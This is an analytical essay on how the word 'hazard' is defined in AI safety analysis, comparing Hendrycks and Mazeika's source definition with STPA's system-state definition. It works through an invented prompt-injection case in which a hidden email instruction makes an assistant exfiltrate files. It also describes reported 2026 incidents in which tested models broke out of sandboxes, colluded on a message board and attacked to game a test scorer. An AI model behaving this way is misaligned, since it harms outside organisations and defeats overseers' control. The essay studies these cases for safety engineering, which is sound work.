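A simpler equation in the textbook multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity. In the textbook's volcano example, the probability is the chance of an eruption, and the severity is low if nobody lives nearby. The longer equation would count the number of people nearby as exposure. In the simpler equation, "severity" therefore means the damage an event does, while in the longer one it means the damage the event is intrinsically able to do. Using the first meaning in the longer equation would count the population twice.

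### Dividing by the ability to cope

Hendrycks and Mazeika extend their equation by dividing by the "ability to cope", the capacity to recover from an accident. They argue that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system. Since existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, they conclude that the risk under this equation is "limitlessly great".

An equation can't show that if its signs only indicate interaction. But if the division is meant literally, risk grows without limit as the ability to cope approaches zero, for any positive values of the other three terms. Halving exposure would then make no difference in the limit, and we could no longer use the equation to rank the measures it was supposed to suggest.

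The same paper has a better tool for this purpose. If a system succeeds with probability p, its reliability in "nines" is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

A success rate of 90% is one nine, and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. Hendrycks and Mazeika calculate that if existential catastrophes occur randomly at a constant rate, one more nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. The calculation shows why further improvement is worthwhile without giving every existential risk the same infinite value. The textbook repeats the argument about dividing by a tiny ability to cope, but it also proposes a usable target, such as less than a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe per century.

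### Fitting the research areas to the equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika then assign each of the four research areas to a term in the equation. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* keeps the scheme with small changes.

| Research area | April 2022 abstract | Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation | 2024 textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstanding hazards | Reduces vulnerability | Reduces the vulnerability of AIs to attacks |
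| Monitoring | Identifying hazards | Reduces exposure | Reduces exposure, by monitoring hazards and avoiding them |
| Alignment | Reducing inherent model hazards | Reduces the prevalence and severity of those hazards | Reduces the hazard level, under the name "control" |
| Systemic safety | Reducing systemic hazards | Reduces all three terms | Deals with hazards in the AI's surroundings |

In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk he gave between the paper and the textbook, Hendrycks (2023) used the scheme to argue against searching for a single solution to alignment. He said researchers should work on several fronts because reducing any of the terms should reduce risk. He described alignment as making a model "inherently less bad", so that it stays safe even if the techniques for controlling it fail. Chemical engineers have a similar idea, and Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Trevor Kletz's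 1978 article "What you don't have, can't leak" for inherent hazards. A student's notes on Hendrycks's online ML safety course, *summary of ml safety course*, give the same scheme with influenza as the hazard.

The scheme fits alignment best, because changing a model's goals resembles replacing a poison with something milder. It fits robustness less well, because the vulnerable party changes. Protective clothing in a chemical plant is worn by the people who might get hurt, whereas robustness researchers make the *model* less vulnerable. If an attacker disguises malicious software so that a neural network fails to detect it, the computer's owner suffers the loss. To the owner, the weak detector is more like a corroded valve in the plant than a missing gas mask.

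Monitoring reduces exposure only if someone acts on the result. A chlorine alarm in the town doesn't protect people until they go indoors or leave. The textbook partly deals with this by adding "avoiding" to "monitoring", but avoiding a hazard requires a person or machine with the authority and time to respond, and the equation has no term for that authority or time.

The textbook applies the scheme to *proxy gaming*, in which a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for its designers' goal without achieving the goal. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The textbook recommends reducing exposure by watching for anomalous behaviour, reducing the hazard level by making AIs pursue an idealised version of the goal and limiting their power, and reducing vulnerability by using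 more accurate proxies, making AIs more robust and depending less on AI.

These suggestions are sensible, but some could easily go under a different term. For example, a more accurate proxy gives the system less to exploit, so it arguably reduces the hazard. The passage also calls proxy gaming a hazard, a risk and a threat within a few lines, even though the textbook has just defined a threat as a hazard with malicious or adversarial intent, which the boat did not have.

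### A systems view alongside a source definition

Hendrycks and Mazeika define hazards differently from Leveson but share her objection to treating accidents as chains of failures. They write that modern systems are full of feedback loops and multiple causes, so it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed to an accident. They cite Leveson for the view that safety is an emergent property of a whole system and reproduce a simplified version of one of her control structures. The factors they list include safety culture, the resources of safety teams, alarm fatigue and pressure from competitors.

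They sometimes use the state sense too, at least in the adjective "hazardous". Their running example is anomaly detection, the automatic flagging of unusual inputs or behaviour. They write that it can improve reliability by catching such behaviour "before the system drifts into a more hazardous state". Here "hazardous" describes a state the system can enter, as a plant can drift from safe operation into an emergency, rather than a source of danger such as chlorine. Leveson and Thomas would want that state specified so that they could write a constraint against it.

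An appendix on uncertainty goes further. If people can't rely on a model's statements of confidence, they may ignore them, which makes "the overall system that monitors and operates AIs more hazardous". Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to a chemical plant with badly calibrated dials, where operators stop reading them and miss the warning signs. Leveson would call the dials feedback and the operators controllers. The system in this passage includes the people as well as the AI, and she would probably draw the boundary in the same place.

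So the source definition is compatible with a systems view. Hendrycks and Mazeika count poor management as a systemic hazard, and they acknowledge that hazards are "neither isolated nor independent". This creates a problem for the textbook's formula, which adds up the risks from "each independent hazard". Expected harms can be added even when hazards tend to occur together, provided that each harm is counted once. But suppose a poor safety culture leads operators to ignore a gas alarm, and people die. Both the culture and the gas are hazards on this definition, and there is no obvious way to divide the deaths between them.

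### Eight speculative hazards and failure modes

Besides the general vocabulary, Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that could contribute to existential risk from powerful AI:

- *Weaponization*: malicious actors repurpose AI to cause destruction, or states build it into their weapons.
- *Enfeeblement*: people delegate so many important functions to machines that they lose the knowledge to govern themselves.
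- *Eroded epistemics*: floods of misinformation and highly persuasive AI systems make people less rational.
- *Proxy misspecification*: AI systems over-optimise a faulty objective, much as platforms that maximise watch time can harm their users' wellbeing.
- *Value lock-in*: the technology perpetuates the values of one powerful group, or society gets stuck in a bad equilibrium.
- *Emergent functionality*: models acquire capabilities or goals that their designers did not anticipate.
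- *Deception*: AI systems mislead people because doing so helps them achieve their goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring.
- *Power-seeking behavior*: AI agents acquire power because it is useful for many different goals, which makes them harder to control.

Hendrycks and Mazeika don't sort the entries into hazards and failure modes, and elsewhere they seem to treat the categories as overlapping. For example, they name dishonesty and power-seeking tendencies as hazards that alignment research should reduce, and describe novel failure modes as a type of hazard that anomaly detection can identify.

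### Root causes, events and activities

Schnitzer and colleagues use the word differently again, equating AI hazards with root causes. They think the narrower definition for road vehicles suits that field, where risk usually comes from a malfunctioning subsystem, but they want a broader one for AI. An AI system can fail by misclassifying a single case, but they also consider a tool that screens job applications and must not discriminate by gender. An engineer couldn't check that requirement by looking at one decision, because it concerns fairness across all the applications.

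The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, defines a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm", and its examples of harm include injury, social disruption and environmental damage. Under this definition, chlorine in a tank is not a hazard, though storing it might be. Using a model to help with a chemical weapon would be a hazard, but the model's ability to help is not, because an ability is neither an event nor an activity. The report has a separate entry for capabilities, and it defines risk as the probability and severity of a harm arising from AI, without mentioning hazards.

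The differences are clear if the screening tool learns from biased records and rejects qualified women. Schnitzer and colleagues would look for the hazard in the biased records. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, the hazard would be the screening. Hendrycks and Mazeika would probably call the model's tendency to discriminate an inherent hazard. Leveson and Thomas would first ask the employer to list unfair treatment as a loss, and might then write the hazard as "the system excludes qualified applicants because of their gender". Under a strict reading of Guide 51, there may be no hazard, because losing a job opportunity is not an injury or damage to property.

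Analysts also disagree about how much else has to go wrong before something counts as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues note that researchers commonly treat goal misspecification as a hazard. They ask whether it is one in any system, or only in a system that is also superintelligent and deliberately scheming. The textbook's shark example suggests that, in the source sense, a badly specified goal is always a hazard but may pose little risk in a weak system. The source sense makes it easy to add a danger to the list, but it doesn't specify which circumstances would make that danger serious.

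## What the source definition loses when dangers are analysed

Almost anything can be a source of danger, so a list of sources can mix things that an analyst has to treat differently. The eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that Hendrycks and Mazeika list are a good test, because an appendix to their paper describes each one in some detail. They wrote the list to guide research, and it may do that well enough, but an analyst needs to know whether each entry is a cause, a state or a loss. The analyst looks for the possible effects of a cause, the possible causes of a loss, and both the possible causes and effects of a state.

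### Sorting the eight entries

The table sorts the entries into five categories. A *cause* is something that can bring about a dangerous state, such as a design flaw or somebody's decision. A *behaviour* is something an AI system does, and a *social trend* is a gradual change in how people live or think. *System state* and *loss* have the same meanings as in STPA. Behaviours and trends can also be causes, so each entry gets the most specific label that fits.

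| Entry | Closest category | Reason | Where the label is arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Cause | Somebody decides to build or repurpose AI for destruction | "An AI system controls nuclear missiles" would be a state |
| Enfeeblement | Social trend | People hand over work to machines and lose skills | Its end point, a humanity that can't govern itself, is a state or a loss |
| Eroded epistemics | Social trend | Misinformation and persuasive AI make people less rational | Some stakeholders would count this as a loss in itself |
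| Proxy misspecification | Cause | Designers give a system a faulty objective | "The system pursues a goal nobody wants" would be a state |
| Value lock-in | System state | A society can't get out of a bad arrangement | It may be the loss itself |
| Emergent functionality | Cause | A model has an ability or goal that nobody anticipated | The operators' ignorance of it is a state, if the system includes them |
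| Deception | Behaviour | An AI system misleads people | "Operators rely on a false report" would be a state |
| Power-seeking behavior | Behaviour | An AI agent acquires power | "An AI system holds power that people can't take back" would be a state |

Sorted this way, the list has three causes, two behaviours, two trends and one state. No entry is purely a loss, but enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in come close.

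Value lock-in is the hardest to place. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that locking in one small group's values could curtail humanity's potential, which makes lock-in look like the outcome they want to avoid. But they also apply the term to groups stuck in a poor equilibrium, which people might still escape with enough effort. The table follows this second usage because an equilibrium is a state.

The labels also depend on where the analyst draws the system boundary. For a company that builds a chatbot, a badly informed public is part of the environment and belongs among the worst-case conditions. A government would count the public as part of the system, so "voters can't tell real evidence from fabricated evidence" could be a hazard to prevent. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't set a boundary for the list, and a single one would hardly fit, since some entries describe one model and others a whole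 civilisation.

### What a mixed list does to an analysis

A single accident can fall under several entries. Suppose an AI system has a faulty objective, develops a goal of preserving itself, acquires power to protect that goal, and hides this from its monitors. If a catastrophe follows, it belongs under proxy misspecification, emergent functionality, power-seeking and deception. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe some of the links between these entries. For instance, they write that seeking power gives a system a reason to pretend to be aligned.

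If four teams each study one entry on the list, and each estimates a 1% chance of a catastrophe involving its entry, the estimates add up to 4%. The true chance of a catastrophe involving at least one of the four could be anywhere from 1%, if every such catastrophe involves all four, to 4%, if none involves more than one. Readers can't tell from the list which figure is closer.

This also affects the list's original purpose, because Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to treat a problem as more important if it influences many existential failure modes rather than one. In their appendix, they credit anomaly detection with helping against four of the eight entries: weaponization, proxy misspecification, emergent functionality and deception. But that number depends on how finely the dangers are divided. The guidance for the paper's X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers, mentions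 "dishonest AI", "deceptive alignment" and "hidden functionality and treacherous turns" separately. Research on honesty would count as addressing one danger on the list of eight and perhaps three in the guidance, although the underlying danger is the same.

The entries also lack the fixed link to a loss that an STPA hazard statement has. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe weaponization as a possible on-ramp to other existential risks, so that entry links to further entries. They write that deceptive AI could undermine human control, and readers have to decide whether losing control is a loss or only a step towards one. The X-Risk Sheet partly makes up for this by asking for a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life or, failing that, be highly beneficial. The answer has to describe an outcome, but it is about the research project and not the hazard,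 so two researchers could link deception to quite different losses without noticing.

The list also mixes levels of description. A similar list for the chlorine plant might contain a corroded valve, chlorine in the air, and the growth of the town towards the plant. All three deserve attention, but ranking them makes little sense, because the valve matters only if it lets chlorine into the air. Hendrycks and Mazeika do have a way to separate levels, which is to divide risks into those of an individual AI system, those of the organisation that operates it, and those of society. They put emergent functionality in the first group and incentives to build AI weapons in the last, but they don't sort the whole list this way.

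Robotics researchers have run into the same trouble with the standard definition. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) adapts HAZOP, a method that looks for deviations from intended behaviour, to the diagrams that software designers draw. The paper calls Guide 51's "potential source of harm" fuzzy because it can refer to a cause or a consequence. It counts only real-world effects as hazards, but makes exceptions. It lists a patient's fall twice, once for a loss of balance that the robot caused and once for one that it didn't, because a designer would need to handle the two completely differently. Leveson and Thomas would write one hazard and leave the causes for later, but the exception is understandable. The paper concludes that choosing the right level takes a lot of expertise, and the definition gives the expert little help.

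Finally, nobody can test whether a list of sources is complete. The guidance for the X-Risk Sheet expands the eight entries to 21 direct hazards, vulnerabilities and failure modes, then ends with "and so on". Leveson (2019), in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, concedes that nobody can ensure completeness in a non-mathematical process, including STPA. But STPA analysts can at least check their hazards against their losses and unsafe control actions, while the eight entries come with no such lists.

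### An invented email assistant

The problems so far concern the list as a whole, but rating sources one at a time can also give wrong numbers. The following example and its figures are fictional.

A company runs an AI assistant that handles email, with a separate session for each task. The assistant reads mail from outside the company in 20% of sessions, holds private files in 30%, and can send messages in 50%. An attacker sends the company an email with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to send the files to the attacker's address.

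The attack is realistic because language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If any one is missing, the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to give the instruction, or no way to get the data out. The hazard in the invented company is therefore that a session combines outside mail, private files and the ability to send messages.

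How often this happens depends on the design. Three possible designs have the same rates for each property taken alone:

- *Separated*: the assistant never opens private files in a session that reads outside mail.
- *Independent*: unrelated settings control the three properties, so each occurs regardless of the others.
- *Bundled*: a "full access" mode, which staff use in 15% of sessions, switches on all three. In every other session the assistant has at most one of them.

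Suppose that one hazardous session in 1,000 meets an attacker, and that every such attack succeeds.

| Design | Outside mail | Private files | Can send | All three | Leaks per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Independent | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3% | 30 |
| Bundled | 20% | 30% | 50% | 15% | 150 |

The 3% comes from multiplying 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The figure could be as high as 20% if every session that reads outside mail also has the other two properties.

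An analyst who lists outside mail, private files and sending as three hazards, and rates each by how often it occurs, will write down the same numbers for all three designs. No formula based on those numbers can distinguish the designs. Multiplying the rates gives the right answer for the independent design and the wrong one for the other two. Rating the severity of each source doesn't help, because the harm from sending a message depends on what else is in the session.

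Even studying the properties in pairs might not be enough. If each pair occurs together exactly as often as in the independent design, the share of sessions with all three can still be anything from 0% to 6%. Leveson and Thomas list several conditions that must hold before analysts can examine parts of a system separately and add up the results. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and have no feedback loops between them, and analysts must be able to study their interactions in pairs. The bundled design clearly breaks the independence condition.

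Real assistants are probably closer to the bundled design than to the independent one. A tool that reads a mailbox brings in untrusted content, since anyone can write to the address, and the mailbox may also hold secrets. In one of Willison's examples, an email asks the assistant to forward its user's password resets. He also describes a single tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that had all three properties. It could read public reports that an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing the stolen information.

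Practitioners have begun to describe the danger as a condition of a session. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which draws on Willison's article, allows an agent at most two of three risky properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect this kind of attack.

The hazard in the example fails Leveson and Thomas's criteria if the company bought the assistant to answer customers' emails using private files. The assistant then has to combine all three properties to do its job, so the combination is no more a hazard than "aircraft in flight" is. The analyst would need a narrower state, such as "the assistant is sending private information to someone the user has not approved". The rates in the table would no longer measure the hazard, and the analyst would have to find out what happens inside those sessions.

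Leveson reports a similar problem with combinations of failures in the Black Hawk helicopter. She and her colleagues applied STPA to the helicopter and compared the results with the official risk assessment, which rated individual failures by severity and likelihood. The assessment rated several failures as relatively unlikely, including the loss of heading information and the loss of internal communication. Leveson argues that a crew may cope with any one of these losses, but that several at once, in poor visibility, could make an accident much more likely. She accepts that assessing every combination is usually infeasible. A list of eight failures has 247 combinations of two or more, and a list of 21 has over two million. An analyst who starts from a state such as "the crew has lost control of the aircraft" can work back to the combinations that would produce it.

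### The reply from the risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika can fairly reply that their equation doesn't require anybody to treat sources as independent. Its multiplication sign stands only for interaction, so an analyst is free to model how the terms depend on one another. For the email assistant, the exact calculation is

P(mail, files and sending) = P(mail) × P(files | mail) × P(sending | mail and files),

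where the vertical bar means "given". In the bundled design, three quarters of the sessions that read outside mail also hold private files, and all of those can send messages. The product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 1, or 15%. In the separated design, the second factor is zero, so the product is zero as well.

An analyst can use the equation to distinguish the designs, but to fill in the last factor, they have to look at sessions that already combine outside mail with private files and find out how many can also send messages. The analyst is then in effect describing a state of the whole system, which is the hazard Leveson and Thomas would have written at the start, even though the source definition didn't require that description.

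The source vocabulary is only partly responsible for the error in the example. Willison calls his three properties "capabilities", which are sources in Hendrycks and Mazeika's sense, and still places the danger in their combination. The error comes from rating the sources separately, which the source definition permits but STPA does not, because an STPA hazard statement has to describe the system as a whole.

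### Khlaaf's complaint about hazards, risks and threats

Heidy Khlaaf wrote *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* for the security firm Trail of Bits in 2023, and it appeared as a preprint in 2026. She complains that AI researchers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the fields that supplied these words distinguish between them. She defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm. Risk concerns how likely the hazard is and how severe it would be. She defines a threat as an undesirable event that can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

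In the email assistant example, the attack is the threat, the session with all three properties is the hazard, and the risk in the bundled design is 150 leaks per million sessions, weighted by how bad a leak would be. The distinction is useful when someone tells the company's managers that "the threat has halved". They need to know whether fewer attackers are writing in or fewer sessions are hazardous, because their own designers could have made only the second change.

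Khlaaf says this matters because people who borrow a word tend to borrow the methods that go with it. Security specialists protect a system from outside threats, while safety engineers try to keep the system from harming its surroundings. She objects to proposals to rank the harms of AI systems with DREAD, which security specialists use to score vulnerabilities. She makes a similar point about "red teaming", which in security means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful output, so a developer could report a successful red-teaming exercise without having tested anyone's ability to respond to an attack.

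Her complaint about the three words is broad, and she doesn't name anyone where she makes it. It doesn't fit Hendrycks and Mazeika very well, since they define "hazard" and "threat" separately. It fits Hendrycks's later textbook better, at least where the book applies all three words to proxy gaming.

Some AI developers justify using safety cases by pointing out that other industries have used them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification works only if the developers also adopt the techniques that made safety cases useful there. The same argument applies to the borrowed word "hazard". Hendrycks and Mazeika say that their concepts from risk analysis have withstood the test of time in dozens of industries. That record supports the way of breaking down risk that Hendrycks and Mazeika adopted from disaster specialists. It gives less support to the list of eight, which no other industry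 has tried.

Khlaaf's own examples show how hard it is to apply a definition consistently. She illustrates the difference between a hazard and a risk with a language model whose completions "encode bias in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups". She rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as occasional, which means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

This hazard clearly meets one of the STPA criteria, since biased completions are something to prevent. Whether it describes the system as a whole depends on where the system boundary is drawn. It does for a company that sells only the model. If a hospital builds an advice service on the model, however, the model is only one component, and its biased text is a cause of whatever the service then does wrong.

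The example has trouble meeting the remaining criterion, that the hazard leads to a loss in some worst case. The statement already includes harm, so the hazard and the loss occur together, and nobody could detect the hazard in time to prevent the loss. "Disproportionately" is also hard to invert into a requirement, because a single completion can't be disproportionate. An engineer would have to compare many completions and decide how large a difference to allow.

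Later in the paper, Khlaaf lists three more hazards in a sample analysis. The table paraphrases all four and pairs each with a state that might replace it.

| Khlaaf's hazard | Result against the STPA criteria | Possible system state |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's completions encode bias that disproportionately harms or benefits groups | Includes the harm | The advice service gives patients with the same symptoms different advice because of their race |
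| A dataset does not properly represent some groups of people | A cause | The system reports a skin cancer as benign |
| An invalid number reaches the speed limit in a self-driving car's planning software | A cause inside one component | The car accelerates without control |
| A data labeller works with material that promotes hate crimes against people of the labeller's gender identity | A state, if the system includes the labellers | Labellers view such material for longer than an agreed limit |

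For the skin cancer and the car, Khlaaf herself gives something close to the state of the system, but in a column headed "Potential Effects". The invalid number also seems to be an error or a fault under her own definitions of those terms, which she gives on the page after her definition of a hazard. The labeller's exposure is the closest of the four to a hazard in the STPA sense. But if labellers have to mark hateful material so that a model can learn to recognise it, some exposure is unavoidable, so the hazard should be defined as exposure above a stated limit.

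None of this makes her examples wrong under MIL-STD-882E, the standard she follows, which requires only that a hazard be a condition. She also says that assessors work at several levels of detail, and she recommends STPA as an additional technique. Her main proposal is that assessors should specify the setting in which people will use an AI system before they look for hazards. This would fix the example of biased completions, because assessors would have to choose between the hospital and some other use. But although she set out to correct loose terminology and used a definition much closer to Leveson and Thomas's than to Guide 51's, her hazards still mix causes with states. Replacing "source" with "condition" is evidently not enough, and the criteria that exclude causes and require a system-level description matter more.

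### What the evidence shows about the cost

No study seems to have measured how much the looser use of "hazard" weakens safety analysis. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) reports a related survey of people who work in safety. Among the problems it asked about, respondents most often rated inexperienced safety engineers and erroneous hazard analyses as having a significant negative impact on their work. Some also mentioned incomplete hazard lists. But these are opinions, and they don't show whether a poor definition caused any of the errors.

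Leveson's comparisons use real projects, but she calls the evidence anecdotal. Besides the Black Hawk, she describes a naval vessel whose operators relied on the official risk assessment and ignored the STPA results. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, in a way that sounded to her like one of the scenarios STPA had identified. The STPA analysis of the Black Hawk included the conditions behind a 1994 friendly-fire accident, in which communication broke down between the helicopter's crew, airborne controllers and fighter pilots, but the official 2012 assessment omitted those conditions. Both analyses came long after the accident, so STPA didn't predict it. In both projects, Leveson also compares STPA with assessments of component *failures*, which are causes under either definition of a hazard.

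The same limit applies to the broader claim in the STPA handbook that the method found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. Leveson and Thomas say that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident the analysts hadn't been told about. That would be impressive evidence for the method, although it comes from the method's developers. But it doesn't show how much the definition contributed, because STPA also uses control structures and a systematic search for dangerous commands.

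*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that AI developers have used an altered definition of safety to promote frameworks that depart from established military standards, and that this endangers defence systems. The paper is concerned with "safety" more than "hazard", and it attributes the danger to the lack of agreed limits on AI risk as well as to the altered definition.

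In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give two groups of analysts the same AI system and method, but a different definition of "hazard", and count how many known accident scenarios each group found. Until then, the case against the source definition rests on argument. The email assistant example shows that separate ratings can hide a large difference between designs, but not how often real analysts make that mistake.

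## What the source definition loses when dangers are controlled

After an analyst has named a danger, somebody has to control it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's work to AI and lists four conditions for control:

- *goal*: the controller has objectives and safety constraints to enforce;
- *action*: it can affect the state of the system;
- *observability*: it can find out that state through feedback or measurement;
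- *model*: it has a model of the process it controls.

A hazard in the state sense fits these conditions easily. An operator at the chlorine plant can take "the plant must not release chlorine" as a goal, close a valve, read a gas detector, and learn how pressure builds in the pipes. If the hazard is the chlorine itself, the goal becomes "have less chlorine" or "keep people away from it", which the plant's designers might act on but the operator can't.

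AI developers have a harder version of this problem. A model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who fix them, so its developer may not want to reduce that ability. A malicious actor doesn't meet the action condition, because the developer can't control who wants to attack a hospital. The developer can control who uses the model and what they get from it, but "an unvetted user gets a working attack from the model" is a state of the system, not a source of harm.

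### Models under test that reached real systems

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of cyber ability. In such a test, a developer asks the model to attack a practice target and switches off some of the usual safeguards to see everything it can do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting the review, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed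 anything.

In August, OpenAI published a technical report on how its models got out of an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity. The models deliberately tried to get past barriers to do well in the test, and OpenAI had not intended any of this.

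Three outside researchers also investigated. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

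### The same danger written twice

An analyst could describe the danger in these tests as a source or as a state. The table lists the controls each description suggests.

| | As a source | As a state |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A model with strong cyber ability | A test in which the model can act on systems outside it |
| Constraint | The model must have less of this ability, or stay away from possible targets and attackers | A model under test must not be able to act on a system whose owner has not agreed; if it can, somebody must detect this and stop the test |
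| Controller | The team that trains the model, and whoever decides who may use it | Whoever builds the test environment, whoever runs the test, and the staff on call |
| Feedback | Scores on tests of cyber ability | Checks of every network connection before the test, and live monitoring during it |

The state version meets Leveson and Thomas's criteria if the system includes the test environment, the staff and any contractors. A test with a practice target doesn't need access to outside systems, but some tests may need real internet access to be realistic. This is why the constraint mentions the owner's agreement.

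Under the source definition, the people running the test have few ways to control the hazard. They can't reduce the model's ability, because they are trying to measure it. They can keep the model away from targets, but then they have to specify which connections it may have, and so they end up defining the hazard as a state of the system.

Collecting the feedback in the source column can also be dangerous. To measure a model's full ability, the developer has to run it without some of its safeguards, and at both companies the harm occurred during that measurement. Anthropic writes that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so a developer has to control the state before trying to control the source.

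Reducing the models' ability might not have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic reports that its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not exploit complex vulnerabilities. A considerably weaker model could probably have done the same. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all three incidents, whichever model was under test.

OpenAI's experiments also suggest that the danger depends heavily on the conditions in which a model runs. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise surrounding infrastructure. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software from ChatGPT instead of the lighter setup that researchers use. A rating of ability alone would be the same in both settings, because the model's ability doesn't change. These are the company's own results,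 and it describes some of the related experiments as preliminary.

The state version also has a weakness, because whether a model "can" act on outside systems depends partly on the model. At Anthropic the connection was open, so almost any model could have used it. At OpenAI a model could act on outside systems only if it could get past the barriers. A test environment with the same settings might therefore be safe for one model and hazardous for the next. Engineers can't tell which state they are in from a network diagram alone, so they also need some measure of the model's ability.

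Testing one agent at a time may underestimate that ability. METR found that the agents on the message board reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some of them risked failing their own task to get information for the others. The relevant ability for the constraint is the combined ability of all the agents that can communicate, even if nobody intended them to.

An analyst who starts from the state also asks how a test could get into it, and so finds causes that have little to do with cyber ability. One cause at OpenAI was impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR says the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. Test designers can remove such tasks, or tell the agent that it may give up, without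 making the model any weaker.

### Who has to enforce the constraint

A constraint has no effect unless somebody is responsible for enforcing it. Dobbe illustrates this with a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the lorry, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged. US investigators found that the car's design let drivers disengage for long periods, and that the system could not have identified a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe infers constraints for the manufacturer as well as the driver. For instance, the car should prevent long periods of inattention, and if its vision system can't detect crossing traffic, the manufacturer should restrict Autopilot to places where that can't cause a hazard.

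Responsibility was unclear in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic and Irregular each had some control over the environment, and neither knew it was connected to the internet. The constraint "no outside access" appeared in the instructions to the model, but apparently nobody had the job of checking that it was true. Anthropic says that checking all the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

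In Dobbe's terms, the model condition failed because the company, the contractor and the AI models all had a false picture of the test environment. The AI models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued, Claude Mythos 5 considered the idea but convinced itself otherwise, and an internal research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Still, an AI model that believes it is in a simulation is a poor choice as the only controller.

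At OpenAI the feedback arrived, but nobody gave the right command. By OpenAI's account:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Staff investigated and linked it to a cyber test, and the staff on call advised that it was not necessary to stop the test.
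- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline.
- On 7 July, cyber tests resumed after some repairs.
- On 8 July, agents began reaching the internet again.
- From 11 to 13 July, they compromised Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity, and it connected this to Hugging Face the next day.

The first of these dates concerns agents in training, in a different set of experiments from the July tests, but the company was already in the state "a model can act on outside systems" more than six weeks before the attack. Leveson and Thomas's types of unsafe control action describe what followed quite well. Staff did not give the stop command in June and gave the restart command too early in July.

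The table uses Dobbe's four conditions to compare the situation before the attack with the changes that OpenAI announced.

| Condition | Before the attack | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Staff on call judged for themselves whether a test should stop | Triggers, graded by severity, that say which behaviour staff must escalate |
| Action | OpenAI had no company-wide tool for halting a whole class of tests | Such a tool, and clearer rules about who may pause work |
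| Observability | Security alerts worked, but monitoring of models' reasoning focused on coding agents | Monitoring of reasoning and actions wherever a model has tools |
| Model | Leaders of the response did not know how significant the message board was | Joint responses by security, safety and alignment staff, and regular attempts to break the barriers |

The most useful change may be a time limit on investigating alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when a test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

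OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an attack is easier to detect when the monitor's designers already know about it. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned remedies. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for deeper independent investigations, in which outsiders could run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

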